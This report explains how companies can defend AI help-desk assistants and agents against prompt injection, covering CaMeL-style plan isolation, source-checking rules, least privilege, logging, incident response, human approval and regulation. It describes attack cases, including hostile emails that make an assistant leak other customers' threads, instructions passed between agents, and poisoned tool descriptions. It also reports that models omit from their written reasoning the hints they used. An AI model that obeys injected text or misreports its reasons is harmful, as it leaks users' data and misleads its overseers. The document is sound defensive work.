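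Even one developer's cards can be hard to compare over time. Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 5's improvement over its predecessor partly on a new benchmark. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra after the card came out, and corrected a set of health results affected by a configuration error. A company choosing a model can best compare candidates by running the same attacks on each one with the company's own tools and safeguards in place.

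### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Companies that deploy agents should therefore plan for some attacks to succeed. If the model follows the injected instructions in 2% of hostile emails, and limits on its tools block 95% of the harmful actions that would result, only one hostile email in 1,000 does harm, provided the two kinds of failure are independent. Chu argues that a control in one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack on another layer, which is a further reason to both train the model to resist injection and limit its tools.

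Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its current task requires. When the help-desk assistant answers a customer's email, it could use an account that can read only that customer's threads. A hostile email could then expose at most the sender's own threads. The ticket system has to enforce this limit, because the model may ignore a prompt that tells it not to read other threads. Questions from staff require wider access and so remain more dangerous, but the assistant does not need its sending and deleting tools to answer them.

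As with separate memories, the assistant then can't reuse one customer's solution for another. Staff could write up common solutions on the wiki without personal details, which takes time but also gives the retriever better pages to find.

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running code or opening files. If the assistant has to run a program to analyse a customer's log file, it can do so on a temporary machine that holds no passwords and can't reach the company's network. This limits damage to other systems, but the program's output is still untrusted outside text when it returns to the prompt.

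The company can also close channels that could leak data. The mail tool could send replies only to the address in the customer's record, and the chat window could refuse to load images from outside the company. EchoLeak got past a list of permitted websites, so any such list should leave out sites that would let an outsider collect the data sent to them. A stricter option is to switch off web access once the assistant has read private data in a session, since even a search query can carry a customer's name.

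### Design patterns

Permissions alone can't separate a good use of a tool from a bad one. The assistant needs to send email, and a hostile message can try to change what it sends. In 2025 Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six design patterns for agents that address this. The patterns share the aim of preventing untrusted text from triggering an action with serious consequences. Five of them, with a help-desk use for each, are:

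| Pattern | How it works | Help-desk use |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Matching a question to one of 20 approved replies |
| Plan, then execute | The model settles on its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Looking up an order and emailing its status |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Counting the emails that ask for refunds |
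| Dual LLM | One model uses tools, and another reads outside text without tools | Summarising a customer's complaint for a ticket |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text from the prompt once the agent no longer needs it | Dropping a customer's original wording before the final reply |

The action selector is the safest of these patterns and the least flexible, because the assistant can take only actions on a predefined list. The plan-then-execute pattern allows more, but it protects only the choice of actions. A hostile email can't add a tool call to the plan, though it may still change the content of a message that the plan sends. In the sixth pattern, the model writes its plan as a program. CaMeL is the best-known example.

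### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti, who led the work on AgentDojo, and a different group of colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to email a customer called Dana the delivery status of the order she mentions in her latest message. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that fetches Dana's latest email, extracts the order number, looks up the order and emails the status to the address in Dana's customer record.
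2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores Dana's email as a variable, so the planning model never sees what she wrote.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. It tracks which values depend on which others, so the delivery status remains linked to the email that supplied the order number.
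5. Before each tool call, a rule examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose Dana's email contains a hidden instruction to forward another customer's thread. The program has no step that reads other threads, and the model that reads the email can't call any tools. At worst, the model returns something other than Dana's order number. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity, a term from computer security. Outside text may influence which existing branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new one.

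An attacker can still tamper with the data. If Dana gives someone else's order number, the program runs as written and fetches that customer's order. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that separating the two models may not stop such attacks, so CaMeL adds its labels and rules to deal with them. Dana is not allowed to read the other customer's order, so the rule denies the email. This works only if the company has labelled its order records correctly.

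Most help-desk email arrives without an employee's request, so the company has to supply the trusted request. It could write one fixed program for each common subject, such as deliveries or refunds, and let the model without tools choose the subject from a list. A hostile email could then make the assistant run the wrong program, but only one the company had written. Emails that fit no subject would go to a person.

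### Security and usefulness

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while performing comparably on ordinary tasks. Tests by other researchers in 2026 confirm the security but not the performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, SecureClaw, keeps the usual loop in which the agent chooses each step after seeing the last result. It completed 59 of the tasks but allowed a small number of attacks to succeed. Ma and colleagues likewise found CaMeL the most effective of the ten defences in the AutoDojo tests, but it reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most on four of five models.

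Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show where the cost comes from. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with its rules switched off and on, and compared it with their own successor, RANDORI. Each system attempted every task three times with each model:

| System | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rules off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |
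| CaMeL, rules on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| RANDORI | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |
| RANDORI without exemptions | 54–63% | 0 of 864 |

The rules nearly halved CaMeL's usefulness and stopped only a few more attacks. Much of the protection came from fixing the plan in advance. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. The rules still have value because they also cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, while the benchmark tests only a fixed set. But a company should test how many of its own tasks the rules block before relying on them.

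RANDORI recovers most of the lost usefulness by allowing exemptions. If the user asks it to pay a bill saved in a file, the amount and the account number have to come from the file, which is outside text. The planning model can write an exemption into the program that allows these particular values in a payment. It does this before the system reads any outside text, so a hostile file can't add one.

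The system also tests and revises its program on a simulated bank until it runs without errors. CaMeL instead lets the planner rewrite a program that fails during the real task, and the error messages can carry traces of outside text back to the planner. CaMeL censors those messages, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues found other gaps in its tracking. For example, CaMeL doesn't label a variable when the program skips the branch that would have changed it, although the skip can reveal a secret.

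RANDORI has a computer proof that outside values can't influence protected actions unless the program contains an exemption. The proof covers the interpreter and assumes that the company has labelled its data sources correctly. The practical evidence is narrower. It comes from only 16 tasks, so the margin of error on the completion rates is about ±20 percentage points, and the researchers have not yet tested the other AgentDojo settings.

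### Checking values without fixing the plan

A fixed plan suits banking tasks better than tasks in which each step depends on the last. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its steps freely and checks only where the sensitive values come from. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and sets a rule for each such value, for instance that the recipient of a payment must appear in the request itself. When the agent tries to make the payment, ordinary software looks for the recipient in the sources the rule permits, and blocks the payment if the recipient isn't there.

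A source counts as trusted only if an attacker can't forge it. The trusted sources are the user's request, messages from a sender whom the user named and the system has authenticated, and protected records such as the user's own past transactions. Rewording a hostile email doesn't help an attacker, because the software doesn't screen for suspicious wording.

On AgentDyn, where every task requires the agent to follow some outside instruction, ROPE kept attack success between 0.2% and 0.3% across four models. With GPT-4o mini, the agent completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks under ROPE and 46.7% without a defence. It completed 18.3% under DRIFT and 6.7% under Progent, which both derive their restrictions from the user's request. ROPE also does well in AutoDojo, but the two have the same lead author, so an independent test would be useful.

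### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarised the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the database had no effect on the first two. But the second agent put its summary into the request it sent to the third, whose planning model treated the whole message as its user's instructions and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

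The same could happen at the help desk if the agent that sorts mail included a customer's words in its request to the agent that writes replies. Multi-CaMeL addresses this by sending instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. In the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are close because few of the benchmark's attacks exploit this gap, but an attacker who knew about the gap would target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, although the loss was modest with the strongest models.

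### What these designs cannot prevent

None of these designs checks whether a document is true. If the wiki page about the VPN gives a false address, a correct plan fetches that address, and every step is permitted. ROPE checks tool calls, so it explicitly excludes attacks that only mislead the user in the agent's reply.

CaMeL's planning model also takes tool descriptions as trusted input, so a hostile instruction in the description of a parcel-tracking tool would reach it without passing through any outside document. ROPE's guarantees likewise assume that no tool or tool description is malicious. With either system, the company still has to vet the tools it installs.

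Some tasks can't have a safe plan because the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document says. Both successful attacks on RANDORI came from one such task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's inventors found the same case in their tests and treated it as outside the threats they meant to stop. Without an exemption, the system blocks the attack but also refuses to pay genuine bills that arrive this way.

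A planner can undo its own protection when a request is this open-ended. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL with its rules switched off sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. The file's contents could then trigger any of those tools, even though the planning model had never read the file.

Other tasks can be planned in advance, but with difficulty. An agent that operates a computer has to react to whatever appears on the screen, so its plan must cover many possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo contained an average of 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while the plans of a version adapted for computer use contained 41.1 and 39.7. Each extra branch is another action that an attacker might be able to select by putting hostile text on the screen.

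At the help desk, fixed plans work well for delivery questions and password resets, because the company knows the steps before it reads the email. They don't suit unusual complaints, where the right response depends on what the customer says. For those, the assistant could read the thread and draft a reply, but only a member of staff could send it.

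## Procedures, standards and human review

Sending draft replies to staff for review helps only if they read them, and most other controls also depend on people maintaining them. Permissions grow as teams add tools, and old test results become much less useful once the vendor has replaced the model. Much of this work is ordinary IT security. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that respondents to a US government consultation on agents widely agreed that established security practices still apply but need adapting.

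### An inventory

A company can't disconnect an agent it has forgotten about. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand recommend that companies keep a registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and have their systems refuse access to any agent or key that isn't listed.

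For an assistant that retrieves documents, the inventory should also show who can write to each source. The help desk's might look like this:

| Component | Who can put text in it | What the assistant can do with it | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki | Any employee | Read | The team responsible for each subject |
| Email archive | Customers and staff | Read | Support manager |
| Long-term memory | The assistant, using text from anyone | Read and write | Support manager |
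| Ticket system | Customers and staff | Read threads, open tickets | IT |
| Mail tool | Anyone who sends an email | Read and send messages | Support manager |
| Parcel-tracking tool | Its publisher, through the description | Look up deliveries | IT |

The memory and the parcel-tracking tool are the easiest rows to leave out, because neither looks like a collection of documents.

### Threats and owners

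The next step is to work out, before launch, what an attacker could do with each row. According to David C, the worst result of a prompt injection in a system that calls tools is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. For the mail tool, that means sending any thread the assistant can read to any address. He suggests that the job may not suit a language model if the company can't tolerate the risk that remains after adding controls.

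He also cites a design rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. At the help desk, this rule has the same effect as least privilege.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe an imaginary company whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The company connects a third-party scheduling component without reviewing what it can access, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can therefore call account-management functions and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions at every request would have limited the damage, and designing in those checks is cheaper than adding them after an incident.

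A company using RAG should also make someone responsible for keeping the documents accurate. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, divides duties among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users, but does not list this duty for any of them.

In one case from the same framework, for example, the Singapore company Cyber Sierra built an agent to fill in security questionnaires and found that it gave wrong answers when the store held several versions of a document, some of them expired. The developers added version and expiry dates to the documents so that the agent used only current ones. No attacker was involved, but CorruptRAG exploits the same uncertainty about which document is current. At the help desk, each wiki page on logins or refunds could have a named owner and a review date. Pages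 that nobody has reviewed would drop out of the index, including some that are still correct.

### Testing releases and changes

IMDA advises companies to test entire workflows repeatedly, in conditions close to real use. The tests should cover whether the agent completes its task, follows company policy, uses the right tools with the right permissions, and handles errors.

One of its cases is a good model for testing access. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel test whether an internal assistant kept to each user's permissions. The testers used seven accounts and covered four business areas. They steered conversations gradually towards data the account wasn't allowed to see, then compared the answers with those an authorised account received. The help desk could do the same with two test customers, each asking indirectly about the other's orders.

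The company should repeat its tests after any change to the model, the system's instructions, the tools, the permissions or the sources. Small test sets can easily miss a change for the worse. Suppose hostile emails hijack the assistant 2% of the time with the old model and 4% with the new one. With 100 test emails per model, the expected numbers of hijackings are two and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 1,100 test emails per model.

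Running a full test after every wiki edit is impractical. Instead, a team can run a few dozen important questions every night and compare the answers with a protected list of expected ones. If the VPN address in an answer changes but the network team hasn't changed the VPN, someone should check the retrieved pages that morning.

A gradual launch limits the harm from anything the tests miss. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on lower-risk systems and without access to MCP servers. It built central logging and a list of approved servers before starting to extend access to other agencies. The help desk could start by having the assistant draft replies for staff, then let it answer delivery questions unaided, and let it handle refunds last.

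### Logs

David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Failed calls deserve particular attention, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. For example, the help desk's only warning may be a dozen refused attempts to open other customers' threads in one afternoon.

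For each answer, the log should record who asked, what the assistant searched for, which version of each passage it retrieved, which model it used, what tools it called and who approved the result. The version matters because an employee could plant a false address on a wiki page and change it back an hour later. The log should also show whose request or email led to each action. In another of the six agencies' examples, an attacker acts through a trusted procurement agent, and the audit log looks legitimate because it shows only the agent's identity.

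The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also advise against giving agents write access to the logs, and recommend holding requests to delete log entries until a person has reviewed them. They acknowledge that agents produce very large, repetitive logs that are hard to extract anything useful from. Storing passage identifiers instead of full text would save space, provided the company keeps old versions of the passages. Full logs also hold customers' private messages, so they need the same access limits and deletion rules as the email archive.

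### Disconnecting the assistant

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They include preparing a quick way to stop an agent, running drills, keeping evidence and strengthening containment before the agent resumes work.

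For the help desk, a plan along these lines would be:

1. Revoke the assistant's credentials for sending messages, then those for reading customer data. An instruction to the model to stop is not enough, because a hijacked model may ignore it.
2. Send new email to staff.
3. Copy the logs, the index and the assistant's memory before changing any of them.
4. Trace the hostile document and remove it, along with every copy and any memory entry based on it.
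5. Warn the people who received a bad answer or whose data leaked.
6. Repeat the original attack on the repaired system, and reconnect the assistant only if the attack fails.

If the company can't tell which documents are bad, it can rebuild the index from sources it trusts and add the others back after checking them. The assistant will answer fewer questions in the meantime.

A drill shows how long staff take to revoke an assistant's password. If they spend half an hour looking for the person who can do it, an assistant that can send 100 messages a minute could send 3,000 in that time. A limit on messages per minute would reduce the harm from a slow response.

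The three agencies' definitions could cause confusion. They use "control incident" for cases where an agent breaks its operator's controls through actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. They don't treat an action caused by prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The same leaked thread could therefore be a control incident or an ordinary cybersecurity incident, depending on whether a hostile email caused the leak. Employees who report a problem won't usually know which it is, so the reporting form shouldn't include that question.

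### Which actions need approval

If the help desk answers 50,000 emails a year, it sends about 200 each working day. At two minutes per draft, checking them all would take nearly seven hours a day. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale, but it gives sending communications as an example of an irreversible action that may need approval. A company therefore has to decide which messages are risky enough to need approval.

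The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend sorting actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The system's designers or operators should decide which ones need approval, because an agent that made the decision could be talked out of asking. The help desk might use these rules:

| Action | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Looking up an order for the customer who placed it | Nobody |
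| Sending a delivery status from the order record to the address on file | Nobody, though staff check a sample |
| Sending a reply that draws on other customers' archived threads | A support employee |
| Sending an attachment, or writing to a new address | A support employee |
| Paying a refund above a fixed amount | A billing employee |
| Deleting tickets | The support manager |

When no approver is available, the software should refuse the action, as IMDA also advises.

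People can check what goes into an agent as well as what comes out. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company described in IMDA's framework, has employees vet outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them. The company expects to drop this step as the agent improves. Vetting every message takes about as much reading as running a help desk without an agent, so it suits low-volume services better.

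### Habitual approval and misleading explanations

People who see many harmless warnings tend to dismiss them. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug-safety alerts in prescribing software and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of the alerts. Overriding an alert can be the right decision, so these figures aren't error rates. But they suggest that asking a professional for confirmation is weak protection when most requests are unimportant.

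Explaining an AI's advice doesn't reliably help people judge it. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's advice. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct, and didn't improve the joint result beyond what people achieved with just the advice and the AI's confidence score. The participants were online workers doing short tasks, without the pressures of a real support queue.

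An explanation can also leave out the real reason for an action. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but an approver still shouldn't treat a model's stated reasons as evidence that an action is safe.

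To detect rubber-stamping, IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. Both figures are ambiguous. If one draft in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of drafts, and someone who never reads them approves 100%. A more direct check is to mix in drafts with known faults and have the software hold back any that the reviewer approves. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 has a measured catch rate of 60%, although with so few drafts the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%.

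### Requests that a reviewer can check

IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that state the risk, because reviewers struggle with long logs and raw data. But a request such as "Reply to a customer about a delivery: approve?" is too short to give the reviewer anything to check. A better one would show the full message, the recipient, whether the address matches the customer's record, whose private data the message contains, where each link leads, and whether any of the content came from an outsider.

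Ordinary software should fill in these details from the pending tool call and the company's records, because a hijacked model could describe a leak as a routine reply. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language, which helps users who can't read the commands themselves. However, if the model that proposes a command also writes the explanation, one injected instruction could corrupt both.

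The reviewer also needs a way to know the right answer. A support employee can't tell whether a VPN address is genuine by looking at it, so the request should show the correct one from the network team beside it. For a complicated reply, it may be better to have the employee edit the draft than approve or reject it. The approval should cover only the exact message and recipient shown, since an attacker could otherwise change either afterwards.

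Broader approvals reduce fatigue but increase risk. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy asks again if a later command looks suspicious, but this safeguard depends on a detector.

### Whether the procedures reduce incidents

The evidence is limited. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give no incident rates for organisations that follow their advice or for those that don't. They also warn that an agent's security is nearly impossible to validate reliably because existing tests only partly capture real conditions. Riggs and colleagues summarise what commenters believe. IMDA's cases are companies' accounts of their own systems. GovTech's lessons from its first phase concern network settings and the burden on approvers.

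Some of the steps have experimental support. Restrictions on tools and on where values can come from blocked nearly all attacks in the tests of CaMeL and ROPE, and repeated attempts exposed weaknesses that single attempts missed. Inventories, named owners and drills rest on expert judgement and experience with other software. The reasoning for them is often strong (for example, nobody can revoke a key they don't know exists), but it doesn't show how many incidents they prevent. A company with a limited budget would do well to restrict the assistant's permissions before spending much on monitoring approvers' response times.

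### The main guidance

Of the main texts on this subject, only the EU's AI Act is law. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has two relevant projects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) presents a draft taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, and *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST now writes "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term doesn't limit the documents to more advanced systems. OWASP's Agent Control Standard (ACS) is a specification for controlling agents while they run.

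| Text | What it asks for | Binding? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy (Hamin) | Common terms for attacks and mitigations | No | Draft, open for comment until 18 December |
| Control overlays (NIST) | Security controls chosen for each type of AI system | Not for private companies | Agent overlays planned; a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI published |
| Joint guidance (Australian Signals Directorate) | Low-risk uses, least privilege, monitoring, human approval | No | Published May 2026 |
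| UK advice on prompt injection (David C) | Awareness, secure design, making attacks harder, monitoring | No | Published December 2025 |
| Singapore framework (IMDA) | Limits on risk, accountable people, technical controls, informed users | No | Version 1.5, updated June 2026 |
| ACS (OWASP) | Points in an agent platform where policies can be enforced | No | Under development |
| EU AI Act | Security, logging and human oversight for high-risk systems | Yes | In force, with high-risk duties postponed |

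NIST's work gives the help desk little to implement yet. Its new taxonomy focuses on attacks on agents and is meant to inform later standards and practice guides (NIST, 2026). *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do.

Plain RAG gets less attention than agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) opened the consultation that Riggs and colleagues summarise. Hansen, in the news site MeriTalk, notes that the request excluded retrieval systems that don't act autonomously, unless they directly affected an agent's security. A company whose assistant only answers questions would therefore find little in the consultation about systems like its own.

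The UK advice is the most specific about prompt injection. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against products that claim to stop injection altogether. He aligns his four steps with a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards body. He fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. Most websites had been built without protection against SQL injection, and it took about a decade of breaches to bring it under control.

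The joint guidance and the Singapore framework differ on how much to entrust to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An assistant that can read every customer's thread would probably not qualify. IMDA's framework includes cases of agents used in recruitment and payroll under strict controls. The payroll agent, from the data-privacy company Terminal 3, works with reference numbers and never receives salaries or bank details. Secure hardware blocks any payment beyond limits set beforehand by a human manager. That design supports IMDA's more permissive position, but only for tasks whose limits someone can state in advance.

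*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum that Singapore's Cyber Security Agency released for public consultation and addressed to owners of agent systems, covers technical controls in more detail.

### The Agent Control Standard

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* aims to let companies inspect what agents access, what they do and why, and control their behaviour as they run. OWASP announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation.

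The standard defines hooks, which are points where an agent platform hands control to other software. When the help-desk assistant is about to send an email, for example, a hook could pass the message to a policy program, which would block it if the recipient doesn't match the customer's record. Because the policy sits outside the agent and the hooks follow a common format, the company could switch to another platform that supports the standard without rewriting its rules.

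ACS doesn't assess whether the rules are good, so a policy that allows every recipient would comply. Support may also be incomplete, since the roadmap in a public copy of the ACS project's README doesn't extend MCP to deny or modify actions until version 3. That copy may be out of date, but a buyer should check whether a product that advertises ACS can block an action or only report it. In Xie and colleagues' tests of claim screening, reporting alone had almost no effect.

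### Legal duties in the EU

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must address inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and attacks that manipulate training data. The Act's term "data poisoning" refers to training data, so a false page in a RAG corpus fits more naturally under inputs designed to cause mistakes.

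Other articles of the Act address many of the same topics as the voluntary guidance. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the companies that use them must generally keep those logs for at least six months. The people who oversee a system must be able to override or stop it, and its design must help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act doesn't specify how to test whether they stay aware of this.

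These duties don't apply yet. Under the new dates given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An ordinary help desk is unlikely to count as high-risk on either ground, though the classification could change if the company also used the assistant to rank job applicants. Data-protection law already applies. If a hostile email makes the assistant send a customer's thread to a stranger, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
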